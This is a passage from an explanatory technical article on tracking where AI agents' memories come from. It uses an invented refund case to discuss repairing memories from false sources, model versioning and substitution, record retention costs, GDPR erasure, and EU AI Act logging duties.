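The worlds come from templates, and each rule is one sentence about structured fields such as dates and attendees. A firm's idea of a "valued customer" is vaguer, and a program may be unable to compute the correct list. Exact recomputation used the same code as the scoring, so its result is an upper bound that real systems are unlikely to reach.

The main results held on 20 new worlds, and the advantage of combining keys with exact recomputation also appeared with 18 other rules. This is good evidence that the results aren't specific to one data set, though all the worlds came from the same generator. The open-weight writers had only 8 to 27 billion parameters, and the Claude models wrote only the rule-based memories.

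The explanation for the citation key's misses is probably the most general finding, because it doesn't depend on the model or the invented data, whereas the percentages depend on both and on how often new records arrive.

### Withdrawing everything derived from a bad source

If a source turns out to be false, the memories derived from it can do harm while the firm is still rebuilding them. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose withdrawing them all first:

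1. The software follows the recorded links from the bad source and takes every descendant out of use.
2. It works out which descendants it could rebuild from the sources that remain.
3. It chooses the ones that are worth the cost.
4. It rebuilds those, parents before children, and returns them to use only if they pass a set of checks.

If the firm decided that the outside email about Northfield was a fraud, it would withdraw the Northfield memory and Model B's later one. Model B would presumably go back to asking a manager, but Model A could write the same false permission again from the two internal emails. Zhao, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a replacement can pass the checks and still be wrong.

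The third step maximises the total value of the replacements minus their weighted cost:

```
total value − λ × total cost
```

`λ` sets how much cost matters, and the main experiments use 0.3. The software can't choose a replacement without also choosing any withdrawn parents it needs. With invented numbers, suppose the Northfield memory has a value of 1 and a cost of 4, and Model B's memory has a value of 1 and a cost of 1:

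```
Northfield memory:   1 − 0.3 × 4  =  −0.2
Model B's memory:    1 − 0.3 × 1  =  +0.7
both:                               +0.5
```

A memory may not be worth rebuilding alone, but if a second memory needs it, rebuilding both can be worthwhile. A standard graph algorithm finds the exact best set to rebuild. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) points out that the values and costs are fixed inputs, so the quality of the result depends on their accuracy.

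Zhao, Dai and colleagues tested this on records of agents using tools (ToolBench) and on long sequences of agent sessions (MemoryArena). Six existing memory systems left 70–94% of the affected items in use. MemoRepair left none, but that follows from its design, because it withdraws everything its links lead to and the tests gave it a complete set of links.

The share of withdrawn items it could safely restore is more informative. Among the candidates for rebuilding, it restored 22–45% on ToolBench and 5–33% on MemoryArena. Trying to rebuild everything would have restored only slightly more, at a higher cost. Most of the withdrawn items therefore stayed out of use.

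The effect on the agent's work is less clear. The published task score comes from a formula that deducts more for an outdated item left in use than for a missing one, so it was bound to favour withdrawal.

The guarantee also fails quickly if links are missing:

| Links missing | Affected items still in use |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

One missing link can hide everything further down the chain. These figures roughly match a chain of 19 links for each item, with each link having a 1% chance of being missing (1 − 0.99^19 is about 17%). Links that a model declares are unlikely to be 99% complete, which is another reason to start a cleanup from the logged inputs.

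### Rebuilding less, and actions that can't be undone

After a routine correction, rebuilding every descendant can be unnecessary. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports that following the full lineage took 10.8 rebuilds per test episode. When a language model judged which parents really supported each memory, six rebuilds were enough to repair 97–100% of the outdated ones. The memories in these controlled tests were governed by rules, so the model's judgements may be less reliable on ordinary emails. Following only the links the model judges to be real support seems reasonable for routine updates, where a missed memory usually does less harm than one planted by an attacker.

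Another approach leaves memories in place and checks them when an agent reads them. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Duan and Sun, 2026) describes Tether, which records the exact version of everything a conclusion depends on and withholds the conclusion if any of those dependencies has failed. In simulated histories, agents had to avoid publishing items whose supporting evidence had failed further back. They wrongly published 62% of these items when they relied on a memory of separate facts, 42% with Mem0 and 0.3% with Tether. With A-Mem or Graphiti the figure was 9%, but those agents rechecked most items anyway. Tether's result applies when the history states how conclusions depend on each other, and Tether performs worse when a weaker writer model misses dependencies.

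A withdrawn memory should be kept, since the finance team still needs the old wording to explain the £2,400 payment. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) pass a change in a memory's validity along the links to the memories that depend on it, but keep outdated memories as history.

The payment itself is harder to deal with. *MemTX* (2026) uses a refund as its running example. When the system revokes a false belief that a customer is eligible, it also sets aside any summary built on that belief, to be rebuilt from the remaining sources. It logs which past actions still can and should be undone, but doesn't undo them. It flags a refund that has already gone out as an effect it can't reverse, so the firm at least has a list of payments to try to recover.

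## What the name of the creating model can tell

A cleanup can also start from the model that wrote the memories. Suppose the firm discovers that Model A often drops qualifying words when it summarises, as it did with "small". The firm can use the `writer_model` field to find the other affected memories. The links to sources don't lead to them, because no email has changed or turned out to be false.

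### Three queries on the Northfield store

The first use of the field is a recall. If Model A's vendor announces that a fault affected summaries in the first ten days of March, the finance team can list what to check:

```
SELECT provenance_id, text
FROM memories
WHERE writer_model = 'model-a'
  AND created_at >= '2026-03-01'
  AND created_at <  '2026-03-11';
```

This returns `mem-7f3a`, but not the memory that Model B wrote after reading it. The team has to follow the lineage from each result to find that memory.

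OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records the release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Three days later, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images, and it advised customers to retry affected workflows. The models kept their names, so a firm that had used them to summarise scanned invoices would need each memory's date as well as the model's name to find the affected ones. It would also need to know which memories came from images.

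The second use is to compare writers. The record doesn't show whether a memory is right, so someone first has to check a random sample against the sources and save the results in a table, here called `reviews`:

```
SELECT writer_model, trigger_type,
       COUNT(*) AS checked, AVG(wrong) AS error_rate
FROM reviews JOIN memories USING (provenance_id)
GROUP BY writer_model, trigger_type;
```

Grouping by the type of trigger prevents a common mistake. With invented results for 1,000 memories from each model:

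| Writer | Errors in nightly summaries | Errors in user requests | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 80 of 800 (10%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) |
| Model B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 16 of 800 (2%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |

Model A's overall error rate is more than twice Model B's because Model A wrote more of the difficult memories. The two are equally accurate at each job.

The third use is to decide what to rebuild after an upgrade. Rebuilding everything Model A wrote may cost too much, so the team could begin with conclusions that go beyond their sources, taking the most frequently retrieved first:

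```
SELECT provenance_id, links
FROM memories
WHERE writer_model = 'model-a' AND kind = 'inferred'
ORDER BY retrieval_count DESC;
```

The retrieval count has to come from the firm's logs. Model A supplied the "inferred" label, so this list will miss any inference that Model A labelled as fact.

### Names that move to new versions

All three queries assume that one name stands for one model. Providers often offer two kinds of name: a snapshot, which identifies a fixed version, and an alias, which points to whichever version the provider chooses. The spelling doesn't reliably distinguish them:

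| Name | What it points to |
| --- | --- |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | A fixed snapshot |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | The newest dated snapshot of that version |
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | A fixed snapshot, despite having no date |
| `gpt-5.6` | `gpt-5.6-sol`, one of three models in the family |
| `gemini-flash-latest` | The newest release of that Gemini variant |
| `chat-latest` | A model that ChatGPT currently uses |

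Claude's naming convention changed with version 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. A developer who knows only the older convention could easily mistake `claude-sonnet-4-6` for an alias. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it moves a "latest" alias, so a firm that keeps those emails can work out which model was running.

OpenAI updated `chat-latest` on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Memories from July and December could therefore have the same writer name but come from different models. It may not be possible to record a more exact name, since OpenAI's *Chat Latest* lists only `chat-latest` itself as a snapshot. Comparing a memory's date with the changelog at least shows which two updates the memory was written between.

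### Changes behind a fixed name

A snapshot fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but a hosted model's behaviour also depends on the software around it. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model ID, but warns that changes to its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can occasionally alter behaviour slightly. A bug in how images were encoded for GPT-6 Sol and Luna had a large enough effect that OpenAI recommended repeating work.

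Companies that host open-weight models may also quantise a model (store its weights as less precise numbers to save memory) or move it to different software or hardware. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends the same prompts to an endpoint (the address where a program sends its requests) at intervals and compares the distributions of answers. In controlled tests, the monitor detected deliberate changes of version, quantisation and serving software. Applied to one model at several hosting companies, it detected substantial differences between companies and over time within a company.

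*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives an idea of how common such changes are. The researchers requested a single token every hour from 189 endpoints for more than four months and tracked the probabilities each model assigned to it. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models. The hosts did not confirm these statistical detections. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method needs token probabilities, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-6 Astra.

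### Substituted models

A seller can also supply a different model from the one it names. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they send the requests. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three popular resellers by asking set questions and matching the answers to a database of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. Two sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

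On six endpoints where the researchers knew the true model, the matching method wrongly flagged an honest endpoint in 3% of tests and missed a substitution in 5%. A 3% error rate would produce about one false alarm among 24 honest endpoints, not eleven. But four of the eleven matched a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller trying to cut costs would have little reason to supply these, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the test or in the seller's set-up. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as support for a substitution, not as proof.

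A customer may not notice from the quality of the work that they are getting a different model from the one they paid for. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B. The two models score almost the same on a set of difficult science questions (44.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 42.9% for Qwen), but GPT-4o-mini scores higher on competition mathematics (14.4% compared with 3.3%).

*API-TAIL* (2026) considers a supplier that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests, chosen at random. If the firm's supplier did this for one request in 20, another model would have written about 50 of every 1,000 memories labelled "model-a", and the firm couldn't tell which 50. An honest supplier may also change the answers by using its own temperature or default system prompt, which makes substitution harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a dishonest supplier may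 recognise test questions and answer those with the real model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to avoid this by using ordinary questions, each sent only once.

All of these tests examine the endpoint at the time of the test, so a pass in December is weak evidence of which model wrote the Northfield memory in March. The memory's seven words are far too few to identify a model by its style. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors usually have to work after the fact, without control over the prompts or settings. For a firm that buys directly from the model's developer, a moving alias is probably a greater risk than fraud.

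### Retired versions

A snapshot's name remains accurate after the provider shuts the model down, but the firm can no longer run that model in a replay. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, or less if safety requires it. The snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07` is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, six months after the announcement. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for some models after they shut down.

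The notice period is therefore the time to compare the old model with its replacement, while both are available. The firm can run them on the same batches of email and save the results.

### What to record with the name

Even the right model name describes only part of what produced a memory. A fuller record for the Northfield memory might contain:

```
"writer": {
  "model_requested": "model-a",
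  "model_reported":  "model-a-2026-02-10",
  "provider":        "direct from developer",
  "system_prompt":   "support-v12",
  "memory_prompt":   "nightly-summary-v7",
  "sampling":        { "temperature": "default" },
  "software":        "assistant 3.4.1",
  "config_hash":     "sha256:c07b..."
}
```

The first two lines distinguish the model name the firm requested from the version the service reported, if any. The provider matters because the same open-weight model can behave differently at two hosting companies.

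The memory-writing prompt may matter as much as the model. If version 7 included the instruction "write one short line per rule", Model A could have dropped the word "small" to follow it. The system prompt can have a similar effect, for instance if it includes an instruction to save customers time. Sampling settings affect how much the summaries vary from run to run. For models that don't allow a custom temperature, such as GPT-6 Astra, the record should show that the default applied. The software version identifies the code that determined how many emails went into one prompt and whether long ones were cut short.

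Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends that every entry include the versions of the model, the record format and the software that runs the agent, because nobody can interpret an old record without them.

### What a configuration hash adds

A configuration hash is a hash of all these settings, written in a fixed order. If two memories have the same hash, the firm used the same settings for both. The team could group 4,000 memories by hash and see at once that something changed between 3 and 4 March. The hash has to exclude values that differ in every run, such as the date or the session ID, or every night will form its own group.

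To find out what changed, the team needs a saved copy of each configuration, just as it needs a saved copy of a hashed source. Without saved configurations, it can hash old versions of its prompts and settings until it finds a match. The hash should cover the text of the prompts, not just labels such as "nightly-summary-v7", because someone may edit a prompt without updating its version number.

Darinor claims that a hash of the full context "proves what ran". That goes too far for a hosted model, because the firm can hash only what it sent and what the service reported. A customer's configuration hash would have stayed the same when OpenAI fixed the image bug, and would also stay the same if a reseller substituted another model and returned the advertised name.

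### When a new model rebuilds the memories

If a firm switches models and still has its sources, the new model can write the memories again. Xu and colleagues used MemShift, the benchmark of synthetic personal records, to test how many correct memories survive this. They kept the records fixed, replaced the model that wrote the memories, and had the new one rebuild every memory. They made three main switches: from a 9-billion-parameter model to another of the same size, from the first model up to a 27-billion-parameter one, and from the larger one back down.

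At each switch, at least 97% of previously correct answers stayed correct in the version of the system where a program checks the new model's values and recomputes most of those that fail. The check accepted only 77–82% of the values, so this result depended heavily on the program.

When the new models rebuilt the memories without that program, 41 of 2,446 previously correct items (1.7%) failed. Of these, 32 were values computed from the person's own definitions, such as "important contacts". At most 360 of the 2,446 items were computed this way, so at least about 9% of the computed values failed, compared with less than 0.5% of the plain facts. A firm with limited time should therefore check conclusions like these before plain facts.

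The high survival rate doesn't hold for every model. Xu and colleagues also tried five other models as the writer, and three of them failed the benchmark's retention test. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share that stayed correct fell to about 95% even with the program's help.

The old model's name was also a poor guide to which memories would fail. Across all eight switches, the new model's accuracy on each type of memory predicted which memories would survive with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.61 for the old model's accuracy. Before rebuilding, a firm would learn more from testing the new model on a sample with known answers than from studying the old model's record.

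### When a new model inherits the memories

Many firms will keep the old memories and just have the new model read them, as happened when Model B took over from Model A. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, measured the effect by changing the writer while keeping the history fixed. They created 48 synthetic histories, each with 160 questions whose answers were random codes, so that no model could know them from training. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each turned every history into free-form notes and into a knowledge graph with fixed fields. Both models then answered questions from both sets of memories:

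| Format | Reader | Accuracy with its own memories | With the other model's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed fields | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed fields | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

For notes, it mattered a great deal which model wrote them. Qwen lost 13 percentage points when it inherited Llama's notes, while Llama gained 10 from Qwen's. In an earlier calibration, Qwen's notes had kept 86% of the necessary evidence and Llama's 65%, although Llama's were longer. Averaging the two directions hides this difference, and the researchers' planned test found no average loss above five points.

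About 80% of the shortfall in accuracy with notes arose when the model wrote them. Rewriting the notes in the new reader's style did not reduce the shortfall, which suggests that missing content was the main problem. In the Northfield case, Model B likewise could not restore the word "small" from a memory that lacked it.

Repairing the notes required the original history. Rewriting them from the notes alone never restored 90% of the accuracy that the new reader achieved with its own notes. With the full history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76, while Llama failed every time because it reached its output limit. A list of everything Model A wrote is therefore much more useful if the firm still has the emails.

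Which model wrote the memories made almost no difference when the fields were fixed, but Goyal and Ray designed those fields around the facts in their test. The readers also accessed the graph differently from the notes, so the format alone may not explain the higher scores. Both models are small by current standards, and the gap could be much larger or smaller for Model A and Model B.

### A suspect model and a wrong memory

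In the invented comparison, Model A made errors in 10% of its nightly summaries. If the firm recalled all of Model A's summaries, nine in ten would be correct, so it should check them against their sources before deleting any. It might reasonably suspend the few that permit payments during the check.

Nor does the name show that Model A caused the error in the Northfield memory. Model B might have written the same sentence from the same emails and prompt. To find out, the team can run both models on the saved batch, with the original memory-writing prompt and with one that asks for every condition to be kept. Suppose the word "small" went missing this often:

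| Writer | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 16 of 20 runs | 2 of 20 runs |
| Model B | 15 of 20 runs | 1 of 20 runs |

Here the prompt made far more difference than the model. If the firm had introduced Model B and the revised prompt on the same day, its error rate would have fallen sharply, and anyone comparing results by model name would have attributed the drop to Model B.

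## Can the records be kept long enough and lawfully?

The finance team can rerun both models on the nightly batch only if the firm saved the emails and the prompt. On 4 March nobody knew which memory would cause trouble, so the firm would have had to save every batch in full. In this batch, 37 of the 40 emails have nothing to do with refunds, and some may contain home addresses, complaints or details of someone's illness. An auditor may want all of it months later, but cost, the model provider's deletion schedule and privacy law push the firm to keep less.

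### What full records cost

Suppose a store holds 10,000 memories with 1 kB of metadata each. Suppose also that the firm saves the prompt behind each memory, and that a prompt has 100,000 tokens, or about 400 kB of text:

```
metadata:   10,000 × 1 kB     =  10 MB
prompts:    10,000 × 400 kB   =   4 GB
```

The prompts take 400 times as much space, but at 4 GB they still fit on a phone. At two cents per gigabyte per month, roughly what cloud storage costs, the firm would pay eight cents a month. Storage cost is therefore a poor reason for a single firm to delete its prompts. A company that ran a million such stores would pay about $80,000 a month for 4 million gigabytes, and might consider more carefully whether to keep the prompts.

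Saving each prompt only once greatly reduces the storage needed. If a nightly job writes 50 memories from one prompt, 10,000 memories come from 200 prompts, which take up 80 MB. The firm also needs the prompts from later runs that read the memories, such as the refund run. An agent that calls its model 50 times in one run sends mostly the same text each time, so the software can save the first prompt and then only the additions.

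If the firm keeps only the small records and the original emails disappear, it loses the following:

| Question | Small record only | Record and saved prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When did Model A write the memory, and for which job? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the finance email say "small"? | Only if someone still has the email | Yes |
| Did any uncited email mention Northfield? | No way to tell | Yes |
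| Would Model A have written this without the outside email? | No way to test | Testable while Model A is available |

The hashes in the small record help if a copy of the original text turns up elsewhere. If the account manager still has the email, the team can convert it to the form the model received, hash it and confirm that Model A read the same text. Darinor suggests hashing everything and, if space is short, saving in full the memories and search results that went into each prompt, because these differ between runs and are the hardest parts to reconstruct.

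### The provider's copy

A firm that saves no records may not be able to get them from its model provider later. Darinor gives OpenAI's default retention period for API data as 30 days. Under "zero data retention" terms, the period is zero. Terms differ between products and contracts, so the firm should check its own.

With a 30-day limit, a provider would delete the prompt behind the Northfield memory by 3 April. If Northfield asked for its refund on 1 April and the finance team noticed the mistake in the middle of the month, the provider might still have the refund prompt but not the one that created the memory. Short retention periods are a bigger problem for systems with memories than for ordinary chatbots, because a mistake and its consequences can be months apart.

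Zero retention protects a firm's customers from a leak or misuse of their data at the provider. But a firm that saves its own copy before each call still holds the same personal data, so the provider's terms address only part of the privacy problem.

### Dead links and saved copies

A link to a source can stop working because a mailbox deletes old messages automatically, a page moves, or IT closes the account of someone who has left. It is worse if the link opens a different document, because the reader sees no error message. The Pew Research Center found in *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Email archives and intranets may lose a larger or smaller share, depending on the firm's policies.

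A saved copy avoids these failures but creates a new one. When someone deletes the original email, they are unlikely to think of the copy attached to a memory. To erase one customer's email completely, the firm might have to find:

- the email itself;
- the saved copy;
- the nightly prompt, which contains it;
- the memory that Model A wrote from it;
- whatever Model B later wrote from that memory;
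- backups of all of these.

Lineage is probably the best way to find them all, so privacy advocates have good reason to want lineage records, even though they add to the data a firm holds.

### The right to erasure

Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can require an organisation to erase their personal data in certain cases. They can do so, for example, when the organisation no longer needs the data, or when they withdraw the consent it relied on and it has no other legal ground for keeping the data. The right has exceptions, notably for data that the organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim.

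Northfield Ltd is a company, so the seven-word memory about it isn't personal data, but the account manager's email is, because it identifies a person. While the firm investigates a possible £2,400 fraud, it can probably keep the three refund emails as evidence for a legal claim. It would find it much harder to use that exception to keep the other 37 emails, or to keep every prompt it has ever sent in case a dispute arises.

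Append-only logs make erasure harder because they are designed to stop anyone from removing history. Even the entry that *MemLineage* logs for a deleted memory, called a tombstone, can reveal too much. It includes the memory's ID, which encodes when the agent wrote the memory. If an employee enters "erased at Jane Smith's request" as the reason for the deletion, her name also goes into a log that nobody can edit. A fixed code such as "erasure request" would keep her name out of the log.

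A tombstone doesn't erase anything, and *MemLineage* doesn't specify what happens to the memory's text. If the firm erases the text, nobody can verify the rest of the record, because the signature covers the text. Signing a hash of the text instead would solve that. To remove the erased memory's ID, the firm would also have to re-sign any later memory that lists it as a parent, because the later memory's signature covers that list.

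### Whether a leftover hash is personal data

The closest official guidance is the *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. A blockchain is a log shared between many parties and built so that none of them can rewrite it. According to PPC Land (2026), which covers the marketing industry, the final version of the guidelines treats a hash of personal data as personal data. The same reasoning should apply to the firm's own log, even if it isn't a blockchain.

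Nobody can turn a hash back into text, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether the hashes match. A UK mobile number has nine digits after the "07", which makes a billion possibilities, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in about a second. Short memories are vulnerable too. For a firm with 20,000 customers, someone could combine each name with 50 likely phrasings, such as "may be refunded without approval", and test the resulting million sentences on a laptop. A long email is much harder to guess, but anyone who has a copy can still use the hash to confirm that the firm's agent read it.

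Adding random bytes, called a salt, to the text before hashing it prevents this guessing as long as the salt is secret. If the firm then destroys the salt, nobody can test guesses. *MemLineage* has a similar protection, perhaps by accident. Its log stores a hash of each memory's ID and signature, and the signature covers 16 random bytes. If the firm erased the rest of the record, including those bytes, the log entry would probably reveal very little. The record's separate hash of the source has no salt, so the firm would have to erase that hash too.

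Destroying the salt stops auditors as well as intruders from using the hash, because auditors check a copy of an email in exactly the way that an intruder tests a guess.

Another option is to encrypt each record and destroy the key when someone asks for erasure, which also makes copies in forgotten backups unreadable. A summary of the 2025 draft on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, lists destroying keys among the EDPB's recommended ways to make data unidentifiable. Bitkom (2025), Germany's digital industry association, asked the EDPB to clarify whether and when this counts as effective deletion. The EDPB also warned, according to PPC Land, that even strong encryption eventually becomes inadequate if records are kept indefinitely, as they are in a permanent log.

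Bitkom also argued that pseudonymised data on a blockchain are not personal data in themselves if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person. The EU's Court of Justice took a partly similar view in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), holding that pseudonymised data may be personal for one holder and not for another. This would help an outside auditor who holds only hashes more than it would help the firm, which has the customer list. Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026) reports that the board was consulting on separate draft guidelines about anonymisation in August.

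The law firm Slaughter and May summarises the final guidelines as preferring a central database wherever one can achieve the same result with less risk. A memory store run by a single company fits that condition quite well. The company can keep emails, memories and unsalted hashes in an ordinary, editable database, and put only random IDs and salted hashes in the permanent log.

### When someone withdraws consent

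Withdrawing access to a source doesn't necessarily stop an agent from using what it learned there. Xu and colleagues tested this on five of MemShift's synthetic worlds. They withdrew one agent's permission to use part of the person's data, then asked questions that the agent should no longer have been able to answer:

| System | Blocked questions still answered | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
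| Stored memories without keys | 94.8% | 91–99% |
| Stored memories with keys | 63.0% | 42–76% |
| No stored memories, search of current records | 3.2% | 0–13% |

The search system did best because it filters the original records each time someone asks. A memory is a separate copy, and the permissions on the original don't automatically apply to it.

With keys, the software withdrew every memory whose recorded inputs overlapped with the blocked data. This still left most of the leak and blocked 36% of the questions the agent was allowed to answer. Xu and colleagues explain that this method blocks the right memories only when the recorded inputs match the true ones. A missing input causes a leak, and an unnecessary one causes a wrongful refusal. The sample of five worlds is small, and the interval for wrongful refusals runs from 0 to 79%.

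All the stored memories in this test came from versions of one research system, and every version leaked. The result is a good reason to test a commercial product's consent controls by asking the product questions, though it doesn't show how much such a product would leak. A settings page may list a source as disconnected while the product still holds memories derived from it.

### What lineage can reveal

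A provenance record can be more sensitive than the memory it describes. Suppose an assistant stores "No meetings on Thursday mornings" for an employee and links it to an email from a cancer clinic. Colleagues who book meetings need the memory, but anyone who can see the link learns that the employee may be ill. Similarly, "Check expense claims over £500 twice" might link to a complaint by a named employee, who would not want the rest of the department to see it.

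Xu and colleagues warn that exported provenance reveals which sources and models produced each memory. They add that memories about one person also contain facts about others, such as where the person's contacts work. Those contacts may never have used the assistant.

Microsoft's *Data Provenance Model for AI Agents* includes a sample record that describes a tool reading a customer's details and gives the data's address as `https://api.internal/customers/12345`. The record doesn't contain the customer's name, but anyone in the company with access to the database could look up number 12345.

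Replacing source names with random IDs gives only partial protection. If the Thursday memory has the same parent ID as a memory about transport to the clinic, readers can still connect the two. It is safer to check permissions separately for each link, and to show readers without access only that a restricted source exists. An auditor with wider access can still see the whole record.

### What the EU AI Act requires

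The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires automatic logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A refund assistant is probably not among them. Three of the Act's articles cover logging:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to detecting risks and substantial changes, and to monitoring the system in use.
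- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, to keep the logs under its control.
- Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer therefore can't rely on a model provider's 30-day copy.

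The exceptions in the two laws are circular, because the AI Act's minimum retention period is subject to data protection law, while the right to erasure has an exception for legal obligations such as the AI Act's. The sensible reading is probably that the required events should be kept for six months with as little personal data as possible, but a court may have to decide the difficult cases.

None of the three articles mentions memories or their sources. Suppose a hiring assistant stores "This candidate can't work evenings" and later ranks the candidate lower because of it. Article 12 seems to cover the creation of that memory, since a false memory could harm the candidate. But a log entry with just the time and the memory's ID might comply. The Act doesn't clearly require a list of parents, so a firm could meet its logging duties and still be unable to explain where the memory came from.

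These duties don't apply yet. According to Fazlioglu's *EU AI Act Compliance Matrix*, a 7 July 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems. For systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Guidance with the old dates is therefore wrong, including Microsoft's page, which still gives 2 August 2026. Microsoft also says Article 10 requires provenance tracking for the data that flow through agents, but that article is mainly about the data used to train and test models. Articles 12, 19 and 26 seem a better fit.

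Dutton (2026), in *The EU AI Act deadline has moved, but data lineage can’t wait*, argues against using the delay as an excuse to stop work. For agent memory, a practical reason to agree is that a system that starts logging sources in December 2027 may still be acting on memories from 2026, and nobody will be able to recover those memories' sources.

### Standards for logging

Technical standards could specify what the Act leaves open. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's summary, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The summary doesn't mention memories or lineage.

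The standard is at or very near publication. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached its final draft by June 2026, and StandICT.eu still lists it as a final draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, already calls it "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its *Artificial intelligence* project page.

The European versions will take longer. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists 14 June 2027 as its planned publication date, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, on a related European logging standard, lists 30 May 2027. If both are published on time, companies will have about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. Following a standard gives a company a legal presumption of compliance only after the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. The EU first cited a standard under the AI Act in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea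 publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), but that standard covers quality management.

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 5181, covers data provenance more generally. ISO (2026) listed it as open for a final vote until 24 September. A firm designing memory records now can't rely on any of these documents to specify which fields to save or for how long.

### The auditor and the privacy advocate

An auditor would argue that the firm can't know in advance which records will matter. The Northfield memory, for example, looked routine for weeks. Records also protect the people they describe. If an agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the customer may need the old prompt to prove it. Wee (2026) makes the related point in *Trust by design* that the more ordinary workplace assistants do without approval, the harder it becomes to reconstruct why they did it.

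The privacy advocate would reply that the prompts saved from a year of nightly batches contain 14,600 emails, of which perhaps a few dozen will ever matter in a dispute. A thief who broke into the archive would get all of them, sorted by date. The firm may also find other uses for the archive, such as checking up on its staff.

The auditor's case is stronger for small records, which cost almost nothing and can leave out most personal details, but the advocate's is stronger for complete prompts, at least after the first few months. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long to keep the material in between and who may read it.

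| Compromise | What an auditor can still do | Remaining privacy risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete full prompts after a fixed period | Read and replay recent runs | Everything in the prompts until then |
| Let only named reviewers open the prompts | Everything | A breach or a dishonest reviewer |
| Keep only the passages the model cited | Compare the memory with its cited evidence | The passages themselves |
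| Keep only salted hashes | Confirm a copy that someone else supplies | Guessing, if the salt leaks |
| Encrypt each person's data with a separate key | Everything until the firm destroys the key | Emails about several people, and forgotten copies of keys |

These work better together. To restrict access, Darinor recommends letting the agent's software add entries to the archive but not read, change or delete them, and giving reviewers separate credentials. This protects the records from both a compromised agent and curious staff.

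The cited passages are the most useful thing to keep for the space they take. In the Northfield record, the three cited spans total 174 characters, while a full prompt might have 400,000. Anyone who reads those passages can see that finance wrote "small" and that only the outsider claimed an agreement. The passages won't include evidence that Model A used but didn't cite, and they don't allow a replay.

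A reasonable schedule for this firm might be:

| Material | How long to keep it |
| --- | --- |
| Full prompts and copies of emails | 90 days |
| Cited passages | While the memory is in use, plus one year |
| IDs, times, trigger, writer model and configuration hash | Three years |

The prompt from 4 March would then be kept until 2 June. If the finance team opened an investigation before that date, it could put a legal hold on the three emails to stop their automatic deletion. Microsoft's sample record has fields for the retention policy, the expiry date and whether a legal hold is on.

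The retention periods are a matter of judgement, and an erasure request can override them. The second row matters most, because many systems count the period from when a record is created and never check whether an agent is still using the memory. An agent could then keep paying refunds because of a memory whose evidence the firm deleted years ago. If the firm must delete the evidence for a permission to pay out money, it should also delete the permission or have someone confirm it again.
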